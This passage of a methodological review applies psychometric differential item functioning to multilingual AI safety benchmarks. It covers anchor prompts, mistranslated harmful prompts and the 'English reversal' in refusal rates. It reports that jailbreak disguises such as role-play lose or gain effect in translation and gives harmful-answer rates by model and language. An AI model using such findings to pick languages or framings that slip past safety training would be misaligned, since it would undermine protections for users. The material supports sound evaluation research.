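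Some DIF in translated items can be repaired, which suggests that the wording was at fault. Allalouf (2018), in *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, had a panel revise 37 of the items flagged in 1999 and gave them to new test-takers. DIF fell for 27 items and rose for eight. Some improvement was likely even without revision, because when items are selected for high DIF, their high values are often partly due to chance. Still, 12 of the decreases were significant, compared with two of the increases.

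### DIF in harmful prompts

For safety prompts, the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who applied all three methods to MultiJail. Mantel-Haenszel mostly failed. It gave no result for about 32% of prompt-language combinations. If every model in a band answers safely in both languages, that band adds zero to both sums in the formula, and if this happens in every band, the common odds ratio is 0 / 0. Where the method did give a result, almost all prompts fell into ETS's class of large DIF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to thresholds designed for small effects. They also classified each prompt by its worst language, and with nine languages, at least one extreme value is likely.

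The methods also gave less consistent results about which prompts were affected than in the Canadian study, where Mantel-Haenszel and Lord's chi-square flagged the same five numerical items in both pairs of samples. On MultiJail, the Lord's chi-square ranking of about 158 prompts correlated at only 0.24 with the Mantel-Haenszel ranking and at 0.36 with the logistic regression ranking. Any one method's list of suspect prompts is therefore a poor guide to which prompts to remove.

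Logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in 5.6 of the nine languages for a typical prompt. This is the most direct sign so far that metric invariance fails for refusals as well as for arithmetic. However, the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so the significance tests count much of the same evidence several times. Dividing the median chi-square for these prompts, 51.8, by 61/16 to correct for this leaves about 14, still well above the significance threshold. The corrected value would be much smaller if the tests also counted the ten answers to each prompt as separate observations.

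An effect size is less sensitive to such repetition. Zhang and colleagues report that the language terms improved the regression's R², a measure of how well it explains the answers, by a median of 0.063. This is moderate by one common guideline and negligible by another. For the 40 prompts they had picked as anchors because they seemed the most stable across languages, the chi-square was much lower, at 20.0, but the improvement in R² was almost the same, at 0.056.

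## Anchor prompts and a common scale

Models fitted separately to the English and Swahili data each have an arbitrary zero, so Lord's chi-square depends on anchor prompts to put both on one scale. But to choose the anchors, analysts need to know which prompts are free of bias, and they can't find that out without a common scale.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use a five-item example to show how much the choice of anchors matters. In a version adapted to safety prompts, a group of AI models is equally cautious in English and Swahili, and every prompt has a discrimination of 1. Translation left the first three prompts unchanged but made the fourth and fifth easier to answer safely, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale.

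| | True shift towards safe answers | Prompt 5 as the anchor | All five as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Models' average trait, Swahili minus English | 0 | +0.8 | +0.28 |

An analyst who picks prompt 5 as the anchor concludes that it is unbiased, that the three sound prompts are biased, and that the models are more cautious in Swahili. An analyst who anchors on all five prompts, setting their average shift to zero, makes smaller errors of the same kind. Neither analyst can detect the mistake from the answers, because all three columns predict the same answers.

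The differences between prompts are the same in every column. Prompt 5 is always 0.2 above prompt 4, so we can tell from the data that translation affected the two differently, but not which of them changed.

Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression match models on their total score. Wallin and Huang point out that this score then serves as the anchor, so any biased prompts in it still distort the comparison.

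### Assumptions that replace a known anchor

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumptions behind the usual anchor methods. One common approach tests each item with all the others as anchors. It works if biases in opposite directions cancel out, but otherwise produces many false alarms. Other methods assume that most items are free of bias. With real data, nobody can check either assumption in advance.

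Analysts use purification to improve a provisional set of anchors. They remove anchors that show bias, realign the scales and test again until the set stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result can depend on the starting set and the order of the steps, and that the final anchors may still include biased items. Each round of tests relies on the anchors from the previous round, so errors in those anchors can persist even when the set stops changing.

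Another solution is to choose the alignment that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. With equal discriminations, this sets the median shift to zero. In the example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method gives the right alignment. It would fail if the shifts were 0, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, because their median is 0.5.

Strobl and colleagues instead use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They look for the alignment at which a few items have most of the bias and the rest have almost none. For the shifts 0, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the index is highest (0.48) at the correct alignment, even though three of the five prompts are biased. But if those three had all shifted by 0.6, both methods would treat them as sound and the other two as biased. This could happen if a translator softened most of the requests in the same way.

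Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the arithmetic problems whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. Among the 250 problems, the standard deviation of a problem's rank averaged 48.5 places, and it was 2.8 for the steadiest problem. But a steady rank is weaker evidence of invariance than a steady difficulty, because the hardest problem on a test can become much harder in translation and still be the hardest.

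### A model for ten languages

Zhang and colleagues needed one scale for all ten languages of MultiJail and all 61 configurations. With some symbols changed to match the ones above, their model is

P(safe) = σ(a_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here i is the prompt, j the configuration and L the language.

| Term | Meaning | Value in English |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j (theta) | The configuration's trait level in English | Estimated |
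| δ_jL (delta) | How much more cautious the configuration is in language L than in English | 0 |
| b_i | The prompt's difficulty in English | Estimated |
| γ_L (gamma) | How much harder the whole test is in language L | 0 |
| τ_iL (tau) | How much harder this prompt is in language L, beyond γ_L | 0 |
| a_i | The prompt's discrimination | Estimated, and the same in every language |

The first bracket is the model's trait in language L, and the second is the prompt's difficulty there. A nonzero τ is uniform DIF. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold that has the same symbol in factor models.)

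Even a moderate τ noticeably changes the rate of harmful answers. At the average discrimination, which was 2.72, a configuration whose trait is 1 above a prompt's difficulty gives a harmful answer 6% of the time. A shift of 0.46 towards greater difficulty, which was the median size of τ, raises that rate to 19%.

The formula leaves two ambiguities in each language's parameters. Adding a constant to γ and subtracting it from every prompt's τ changes no prediction, and neither does adding a constant to both γ and every configuration's δ. Anchors resolve the first ambiguity by fixing some τ values at zero, but they do not resolve the second.

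### Choosing forty anchors

Zhang and colleagues first tried purification. They set aside prompts that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, since these reveal little about differences between models. Purification then rejected every remaining prompt. They explain that requiring stability in all ten languages was too strict, because a prompt can be stable in one language and shift in another.

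Repeated testing makes the requirement even stricter. An unbiased prompt passes nine independent tests at the 5% level only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). With up to 610 answers per prompt in each language, the tests can also flag shifts too small to matter.

Without the filter, purification found anchors, but they covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The estimates of γ and τ then correlated at 0.943 in absolute value, so the analysis could barely separate a language's general difficulty from the shifts of individual prompts.

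Zhang and colleagues used their own rule, based on Lord's chi-square, to choose 40 anchor prompts that seemed relatively stable. A tight prior holds the τ values of these anchors close to zero. The other 275 prompts get a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values towards zero but lets a few stay large. They report that γ and a language's average τ correlated at 0.08 under the horseshoe prior and at −0.19 under a normal one. With only nine languages besides English, that difference could easily be due to chance.

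A horseshoe prior suits a test in which a few prompts have changed a lot and the rest hardly at all, but the estimates don't fit that pattern well. When Zhang and colleagues sorted all 9,450 prompt-language pairs by the size of τ, the four quarters averaged 0.02, 0.22, 0.53 and 1.57. The lowest quarter must include most of the English pairs and anchors, whose values are zero or nearly zero by design. Wallin and Huang caution that when DIF is widespread, a method that favours sparse shifts may produce the wrong scale.

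Lord's chi-square also needs a common scale, so the choice of anchors was circular. Zhang and colleagues checked the anchors with Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression to reduce this concern. The anchors showed less DIF than the other prompts on most measures, but logistic regression still flagged each anchor for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages. These checks offer only limited reassurance because they match configurations on a total score that may itself include biased prompts.

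### A test with known biases

Researchers can use simulated data to test how well a rule finds sound anchors, because they decide which prompts are biased. Zhang and colleagues simulated 61 configurations, 315 prompts and ten languages, with trait levels and language effects similar to their estimates from real data. They varied the share of biased prompts and the direction of the bias, and repeated each of the 12 conditions 300 times. In the balanced and one-direction conditions, every bias was 0.46 in size. In the mixed condition, they drew the biases from their real-data estimates of τ, 59% of which were positive.

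The table gives the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were in fact biased.

| Biased prompts in the test | Balanced directions | Mixed, as estimated | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The rule works very well when the biases balance, with at most 4% of the anchors biased. When half the prompts are biased in the same direction, 60% of the anchors are biased, compared with about 50% if they were chosen at random. If each of those biased anchors is off by 0.46, the average across all anchors is off by about 0.28. The analysis would then shift the results for the whole language by roughly that amount, and unbiased prompts would look biased in the opposite direction.

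Nobody knows which column describes MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues treat the middle one, which looks like the natural choice, as a check of self-consistency rather than independent validation, because they obtained its biases from estimates that already depended on their anchors. The estimates of τ would look balanced even if the anchors had hidden a bias shared by most Swahili prompts.

The simulation was also easier than the real task in two ways. Each simulated prompt had the same discrimination in every language, so the simulation did not test the rule under non-uniform DIF. The simulated configurations had independent trait levels, whereas the real ones are variants of only 16 base models.

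### Which prompts shifted

In Javanese, 44% of the 275 non-anchor prompts were harder than in English after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Bengali was in this lower range although it also has relatively little text on the web, so the amount of web text alone doesn't explain the pattern.

A prompt counts towards these shares if its τ is larger than the absolute value of γ. Its total shift is γ + τ, so this condition means "harder than in English" only when γ is negative, which is when the test as a whole is easier in the other language. The shares therefore depend on the estimate of γ as well as on the prompts. For example, Swahili's average τ had a size of 0.60, smaller than Korean's 0.78, yet a larger share of Swahili prompts counted as harder. Either Swahili's shifts were more often in the harmful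 direction or its γ was closer to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the harm categories of the 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ. (A prompt can belong to several categories.)

| Harm category | Pairs in the top 100 | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18 | 4.02 |
| Fraud and deception | 10 | 2.78 |
| Property crime and vandalism | 3 | 2.74 |
| Weapons | 16 | 2.70 |
| Violence and incitement | 23 | 2.44 |
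| Discrimination and injustice | 9 | 2.17 |

They conclude that gaps tend to be larger for concrete, physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. But the average for theft is high largely because of one prompt, a request for help hot-wiring a car, which lost its meaning in some translations. That prompt accounts for seven of the 15 highest values. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Across all pairs, language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so a prompt's category is a poor predictor of whether it will shift.

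The largest values are also imprecise. For the hot-wiring prompt, τ was 8.2 in Bengali, where models answered it safely 43% of the time. Since the average trait level was about 1.3, the prompt's English difficulty must have been around −7. At that level nearly every English answer is a refusal, so a difficulty of −7 is hard to distinguish from one of −5. The prompt's difficulty clearly differs between the two languages, but the estimate is as high as 8.2 largely because of the ceiling in English.

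The choice of reference language also affects which gaps rank highest. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 highest gaps shared about 55 entries on average, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Almost half of such a list therefore depends on the reference language, which matters because a developer could reasonably use the list to decide which translations to check first.

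Predictions of hidden answers suggest that the prompt-specific shifts are more than noise. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, adding τ raised the statistical model's chance of ranking a safe answer above a harmful one from 0.89 to 0.94. When they hid a family of AI models, the full statistical model reached 0.83. A simple table of how often the remaining AI models answered each prompt safely in each language did slightly better, at 0.86.

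### More cautious models or an easier test

Good predictions can't resolve the second ambiguity in the formula, between γ and δ. When the anchors are tied to zero, only the priors determine how much of a general gap is attributed to the test and how much to the models.

The estimated δ averaged about −0.26 outside English, which suggests that the models were slightly less cautious in other languages. Adding 0.26 to every δ and every γ would describe the same answers equally well. The models would then be as cautious on average in other languages as in English, and the test would be harder in each language than first estimated. More prompts would also count as harder than in English, because each γ would rise, and the shares of 44% and 34% would increase.

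*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, uses the opposite convention. It assumes that each question is equally hard in every language and attributes all remaining differences to the models' ability in that language. In effect, γ and τ are both zero and every question is an anchor. This makes comparisons between languages simple, but errors caused by a mistranslation count as a lack of ability. In a safety study with the same convention, the effect of a softened translation would count as a lack of caution.

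Differences in δ between configurations are the same under all of these conventions. Claims about which models lose the most caution in a language are therefore better supported than claims about how much caution models lose in general, provided that discrimination doesn't depend on the language.

### Models that are least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations, mostly versions of Grok, gave their most harmful answers in English. Zhang and colleagues call this the English reversal. It is the most surprising result, and it can be seen without a statistical model.

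| Grok configurations | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning (8) | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| With reasoning (8) | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| All (16) | 22.0% | 12.3% |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it understood them less well. They found incomprehension in 2.2% of its answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing those answers along with blocked requests changed the rate of harmful answers in each language by less than one percentage point. Javanese had the most, 2,040 out of 50,400 answers. Even if all of those had been harmful, the Javanese rate would have been about 20%, still below the English rate.

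This rules out obvious failure to understand the requests as the main cause. Subtler misunderstandings are harder to rule out, because the check counted any answer that engaged with the content as genuine. For example, a model that misread a request as harmless and gave harmless advice would have passed.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, which used Google Translate, whereas MultiJail is supposed to have human translations. One set of translators is therefore unlikely to have caused it. However, both datasets started from English prompts, so neither can show what would happen with requests that Bengali or Javanese speakers wrote themselves.

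Zhang and colleagues argue against a general translation effect. They would expect unfamiliar translated prompts to make models less safe, but the opposite happened. All models also received the same translations, so a fault in the prompts shouldn't affect Grok and GPT differently. They have no explanation of the mechanism, but suggest that developers may have trained their models to balance helpfulness and safety differently.

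Other studies give mixed support. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compared models' scores on English prompts with their scores across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A score of 1 means refusal and 0 means full compliance. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 across all four languages, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 and 0.48. Most other models were slightly less safe outside English or showed no difference, and Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both. The DeepSeek differences are in the same direction as those found by Zhang and colleagues, but with 670 English prompts they are close to the limit of what chance could produce.

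*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, none of them Grok models. Harmful-response rates averaged 24.5% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% across English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, had a lower rate in the first group, by at most 1.5 points. Because English is only one of four languages in the second group, these averages neither confirm nor refute the reversal.

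The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compares languages more directly. It gave 14 models prompts about national security and public safety in English and in Korean translation. On a 100-point scale of harmful detail, the Korean answers scored 10.2 points lower on average (95% interval 9.3 to 11.1). The pattern of less harmful answers outside English is therefore not limited to Grok and DeepSeek. The Korean answers were also half as long, which leaves less room for harmful detail, but yes-or-no scoring showed the same pattern.

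Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small or fast versions of earlier models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the frontier models of late 2026. The reversal they found in these models depends so strongly on the developer that it could easily look different in the models' successors.

### When discrimination depends on the language

In the formula, a has no subscript for the language, so a prompt must separate cautious models from lax ones equally sharply in English and in Javanese. This is metric invariance. Zhang and colleagues assume it without testing it, and the widespread non-uniform DIF in their own logistic regressions is evidence against it.

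Wallin and Huang explain that when prompts' discriminations can differ between groups, a common scale needs a common unit as well as a common zero. The anchor prompts must then discriminate equally in every language, and those chosen for MultiJail often don't.

Unequal discrimination could produce part of the English reversal. No study has tested this, so the following example relies on the formula alone. Suppose that in another language the test is easier by 1 (γ = −1) but its discrimination is half as high. Each model's trait is the same in both languages, so every δ is 0.

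| Model | Trait minus English difficulty | Harmful in English (a = 2) | Harmful in the other language (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.5 | 27% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Cautious | 2 | 2% | 5% |

The lax model looks safer outside English and the cautious one looks less safe, although neither model's caution has changed. The lower difficulty raises every model's score, but the lower discrimination reduces the scores of models that usually refuse, and for the cautious model the reduction is larger. An analyst who assumed equal discrimination would attribute the difference to δ and report that the two models respond to the language in opposite ways.

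The example also shows that shared translations can affect model families differently if the families differ in caution and the translated prompts discriminate less well. Grok is by far the least cautious family in the sample, so its reversal fits this explanation.

DeepSeek's results don't fit this explanation. It is among the safest model families, with about 2.8% harmful answers in one configuration, yet all four of its configurations did worst in English. If the direction of the change depended only on caution, less cautious models should have reversed too. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers about 6.5% of the time, and some Google and OpenAI configurations may have had higher rates, but only two of the 41 configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reversed. Unequal discrimination can therefore explain at most part of the pattern.

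A statistical model with a separate discrimination parameter for each prompt in each language would test this directly, but it would need 2,835 additional parameters, estimated from effectively 16 AI models. A simpler check would compare configurations with similar English rates. If Grok with reasoning still became safer in Bengali while equally cautious models from other developers became less safe, caution and a shared loss of discrimination could not explain the difference.

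## Translation and the cultural meaning of prompts

DIF statistics can show that a prompt became easier or harder in another language, but not why. Fons van de Vijver and his colleagues sorted the possible causes into construct bias, method bias and item bias.

Construct bias means that the attribute itself, or the behaviour that reveals it, differs between cultures. A Western questionnaire about being a good son or daughter might leave out caring for ageing parents, which is central to the idea in China. Similarly, a safety test made of translated American requests leaves out harms that exist only elsewhere. Many South Korean tenants, for example, pay a large lump-sum deposit called *jeonse*, and swindlers have devised frauds that exploit it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that translating generic English prompts would not uncover such a scam.

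Method bias comes from how a test is done and affects most or all of its items. *ROK-FORTRESS* refined its English jailbreaks through repeated trials on mostly American models. These jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, for instance as role-play, and translation into Korean may have made the disguises less effective across the whole test.

Item bias affects single items. For example, in MultiJail's Bengali version, a request for help to "hot-wire a car" became a question about how to warm a car.

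Differential item functioning (DIF) methods can detect item bias but not a method bias that shifts every prompt equally, and no analysis of the answers can reveal a kind of harm that no prompt covers. Test developers therefore have to address much of the problem while writing and translating the prompts.

### How psychologists adapt tests

The International Test Commission, an association of psychologists and testing organisations, publishes guidelines for adapting tests to new languages. The second edition, from 2017, contains 18 guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should check that the construct means much the same in the new population before translation begins. Translators should know the culture and the subject as well as the language. Developers should then try out the adapted test and collect statistical evidence that it is equivalent to the original.

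The European Social Survey uses team translation. Two translators work independently, discuss their drafts with a reviewer, and leave anything unresolved to an adjudicator. The team then pretests the questions and documents its decisions.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, recommends double translation from two source languages. One translator works from English and another from French, and a third person merges the drafts. Having two sources makes it easier to notice when a phrase is peculiar to English. A French version of MultiJail would probably have exposed "hot-wire" and "roofie" (to drug someone's drink) as slang before anyone tried to translate them into Bengali.

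In cognitive interviews, researchers ask people to answer a draft question and explain what they took it to mean. For a safety prompt, they could ask Bengali speakers what the writer wants and how alarming the request sounds. The nearest equivalent for the AI models being tested is to ask them to restate the prompt, as *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* did with Gemini. However, a model can restate a request correctly without recognising the threat.

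Safety researchers often check a translated prompt by back-translation, translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. *ROK-FORTRESS* used this as the last step in adapting its culture-specific prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) scores the similarity between the two English versions from 0 to 100.

Back-translation is cheap and catches gross errors, but it can miss the errors that matter most for safety. In MultiJail, a question about selling drugs to children uses a Bengali word for medicine. The English word "drugs" can mean medicines or illegal drugs, so a back-translator could easily write "drugs" and hide the mistake. Back-translators also tend to repair clumsy sentences by guessing what the original said. An idiom translated word for word may come back perfectly even though the translation means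 nothing to native speakers. Back-translation also compares two English texts, so it can't show whether the Bengali prompt sounds more polite or less threatening than the original.

### Translation errors in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues examined whether poor translation explains the prompt-specific shifts (τ) in their fitted model. They scored the translations with four automatic metrics, and the scores correlated with τ at only about −0.10. The square of that correlation is 0.01, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ.

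They also had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 translations in that language from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 scored 1 or 2 and another 66 had noticeable problems. Together these make up 11%, which is high for a benchmark reportedly translated by native speakers. The ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

The correlations could be low even if a few bad translations did serious damage. Translations rated 1 or 2 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5, but only 4% of translations were rated 1 or 2. If τ has a standard deviation of about 1, a difference of 0.45 in 4% of cases explains only 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.45² = 0.8% of the variance.

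The 1% is also an estimate for the metrics, which are poor substitutes for human judgment. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. Nobody rated the Javanese and Swahili translations, although those languages had the largest shares of prompts that became harder.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests that translation noise has a limited effect on overall rates of harmful answers. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HarmBench prompts in English and in machine translation. The model gave no harmful answers to the 75 English prompts, but 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were harmful across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Keeping only prompts on which two translators roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. This check can't catch errors that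 both translators made, and slang is a likely source of such errors.

Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme values of τ in the three rated languages, compared with two expected by chance.

| English prompt | Language | What the translation asks about | τ | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Bengali | Warming a car | 8.2 | 43% |
| Hot-wiring a car | Chinese | Starting a car by connecting wires | 2.4 | 88% |
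| Selling drugs to children | Bengali | Selling medicine to children | 5.2 | 70% |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drinking someone's drink | 1.8 | 91% |
| Drugging someone's drink | Bengali | Drinking someone's drink | 1.7 | 94% |
| Which country to attack with nuclear weapons | Bengali | Which country to let build nuclear weapons | 1.3 | 69% |

If the six cases were independent, an excess this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But they come from only four prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

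It is odd that the judge marked 57% of answers to a question about warming a car as harmful. Some models may have guessed the original meaning. The judge may also have marked harmless advice as harmful because its scale had no clear place for a helpful answer to a harmless question. In that case, the mistranslation made models look less safe even though their answers were harmless.

Mistranslation doesn't fully explain even the hot-wiring prompt. Its τ was 5.0 or more in seven of the nine languages, including 7.9 in Thai, where the translation isn't among the severe errors. When a prompt shifts in the same direction in almost every language, the reference language may be the unusual one. "Hot-wire" strongly suggests a crime, and models refuse the prompt almost every time in English, whereas a plain description of the same act could sound like a question about car repair.

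### Well-translated prompts with a different meaning

Thirty of the 50 most extreme cases had a perfect translation rating, so something other than translation errors must explain most of them. The native speakers checked these 30 for cultural or conceptual mismatches and found them in 12 cases. Some prompts referred to things foreign to the target culture, such as American Social Security numbers or the FBI. In five of the 12, the translation kept the meaning but changed the framing, making the request seem less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal.

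Twelve mismatches in 30 prompts is a rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. The lack of a comparison group is a greater weakness than this imprecision. MultiJail contains many American references, and nobody counted the mismatches among well-translated prompts that did not shift. If 5 of 30 such prompts also had a mismatch, the difference would be borderline significant. If 12 did, cultural mismatch would not help explain the shifts. Each language also had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether another speaker would have agreed.

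The annotators judged how a prompt would strike people in their culture, but the prompts were used to test language models. A Bengali reader may not see a Social Security number as sensitive, while a model trained on vast amounts of English text has almost certainly learned that it is. The model may or may not apply that knowledge when the request is in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible contributor to the extreme cases but don't claim to have confirmed it.

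### Changing the wording or the setting

A literal translation keeps each prompt matched to its original, so researchers can compare languages item by item, but it may lose the original's threat. Local wording can preserve the threat, but the more a writer changes, the less comparable the two versions become. Researchers can measure the effect of local wording by giving models both the literal and the locally worded prompts in the same language.

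In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called LoDNA. They used Google Translate to translate prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety benchmark, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations to produce a literal version, then rewrote each prompt as people in their community would put it.

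They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring how likely a model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. They chose this measure over judged answers because they consider language-model judges unreliable in these languages. The probability of a refusal opening averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

Hausa had 3.57% and 3.95%, and the other three languages were all below 0.25%. These figures suggest that localisation made little difference, but with probabilities so close to zero, there was hardly any room for localised prompts to score lower. The figures cover only refusals in specific wording, so they are not refusal rates, and there is no English figure for comparison.

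The second measure is based on the models' internal states. In English, the average state for harmful prompts differs from the average for safe ones in a direction that earlier research linked to refusal. Oppong and colleagues calculated how far harmful prompts in the African languages moved the model in that direction, as a percentage of the English distance. For literal prompts, the result was between −7.5% and 8.6% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Llama in Swahili. Localised prompts scored lower than literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but by only about one percentage point on average.

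The loss between English and the African languages is far larger than any effect of local wording. Some of this loss may come from the comparison prompts, because the safe English prompts came from a safety dataset and the safe Twi sentences came from a collection of translated text. The two directions may therefore reflect differences in topic and style as well as harmfulness. Localisation may also have had a small effect because some prompts changed so little. In one Swahili pair, about opening a fake bank account, the only difference is a more colloquial word for "fake".

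*ROK-FORTRESS* varied the cultural setting of some of its prompts as well as their language. Of its 1,235 prompts, 565 have no local references and exist in English and Korean. The other 670 mention particular people, places or institutions, and each has four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). Switching to a Korean setting lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, compared with about 10 for switching to the Korean language. When the prompts were in English, all 14 models gave less harmful answers if the setting was Korean. One possible reason is that the score counts specific harmful details, and the models may know fewer of them about Korean facilities.

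The language effect depended heavily on prompt style. When the team removed the jailbreak disguises and made the same requests in a sentence or two, models complied only 0.9 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. The five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five general-purpose open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, complied more, by 6.0 points. The two experiments used different measures, and low compliance with the plain requests (9.6% on average) left less room for a gap, but neither easily explains a change of direction. For the open models, at least, much of the apparent safety in Korean probably came from jailbreaks that worked less well in translation.

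*ROK-FORTRESS* cites a contrary result on localisation from CAGE, a benchmark in which Korean-adapted prompts were more effective than direct translations. CAGE used a language model to write its adapted prompts, whereas the *ROK-FORTRESS* translators kept the harmful intent fixed and replaced the names. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "localised" can mean anything from one changed word to a new request.

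### Prompts written for one country

Choi and colleagues went further and generated separate prompts for each of ten countries, each with one language. A language model with web search proposed harms specific to each country, other models wrote and screened requests in the local language, and two native speakers per country made the final selection. An automated attacker then disguised the requests, which produced 450 jailbreaks per country. (Another 100 scenarios per country test whether models notice cultural taboos, which brings the total to 5,500.)

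Each country has 50 harm subcategories, half of which are the same in every country. Choi and colleagues intend these shared subcategories for comparisons between countries, but the countries have no prompts in common. The phishing prompts, for example, describe a different scam in each country, involving local banks or messaging apps.

| Harmful-response rate | United States (English) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) |
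|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Average of ten models | 34.5% | 52.8% | 57.0% |

On average, models appeared least safe in the UAE, but this may be because the Emirati prompts are better attacks. The same ten models answered prompts in every country, so in principle they could be used to link the scales in place of common prompts. That would require assuming that each model is equally cautious in every language, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

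Even differences between models are harder to interpret here than with matched prompts. Llama was safer in the UAE than in the United States, while the other three models in the table were less safe. The Emirati attacks may work better on some models than others, especially since the attacker kept only prompts that had worked on one of three older models from OpenAI and Google. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may affect models unequally, and that they can't separate the effects of language and country because they used only one language per country.

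Grok 4.20 was by far the safest in English, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for earlier Grok models. Grok may have changed between versions, or the English reversal may depend on the short, direct requests in MultiJail. We can't tell which, because the two studies share neither models nor prompts.

These prompts can support conclusions about only one country at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the Korean attacks and GPT-5.4 to 45.3%. Native speakers had checked that the underlying requests were realistic for Korea, so for someone choosing a model for Korean users, these rates are probably more useful than either model's score on translated American prompts.

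### A test with matched and local prompts

Some benchmarks combine translated and locally written prompts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes both, along with culturally adapted prompts, in 12 languages. Zhang and colleagues note that only a fraction of its prompts are locally written and that these have no counterparts in other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes IndoSafety as a translated set with added prompts about Indonesian matters such as regional separatism and local religious tensions.

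The missing counterparts matter less if the test also contains enough sound matched prompts to serve as anchors. Suppose the matched prompts put a model's trait level in Korean at 2, and every prompt has a discrimination of 1. A matched prompt that the model answers safely 88% of the time then has a difficulty of 0, and a locally written prompt about deposit fraud that it answers safely 50% of the time has a difficulty of 2. The local prompt is now on the common scale, although it exists only in Korean.

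If the matched block contains a hidden shift that affects the whole Korean test, the trait and both difficulties shift by the same amount, so the deposit prompt remains 2 units harder than the matched one. The gap between local and matched prompts within a language is therefore more reliable than a comparison between languages. It can show, for example, that a model handles Korean frauds worse than generic ones. The average difficulties of the Korean and Emirati local blocks can't show which country's users get a safer model, because they depend on which harms the prompt writers chose and how well they wrote the prompts.

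All of this assumes that local and matched prompts measure the same trait. If they don't, the local block needs a separate score.

The matched block also has to be fairly large. If the prompts' shifts vary with a standard deviation of about 1, the average of ten randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32, which is larger than the average loss of caution outside English that Zhang and colleagues estimated (0.26). With 40 prompts the standard error is 0.16, and it would be smaller if the writers avoided slang and national institutions from the start. For English and Korean, the prompts could be drawn from the 565 in *ROK-FORTRESS* that have no local references. But adding prompts would not remove a bias that they all share, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, warn that equivalence across languages is difficult to achieve even when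 testers rewrite every prompt from scratch.

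## Errors of the judge that differ by language

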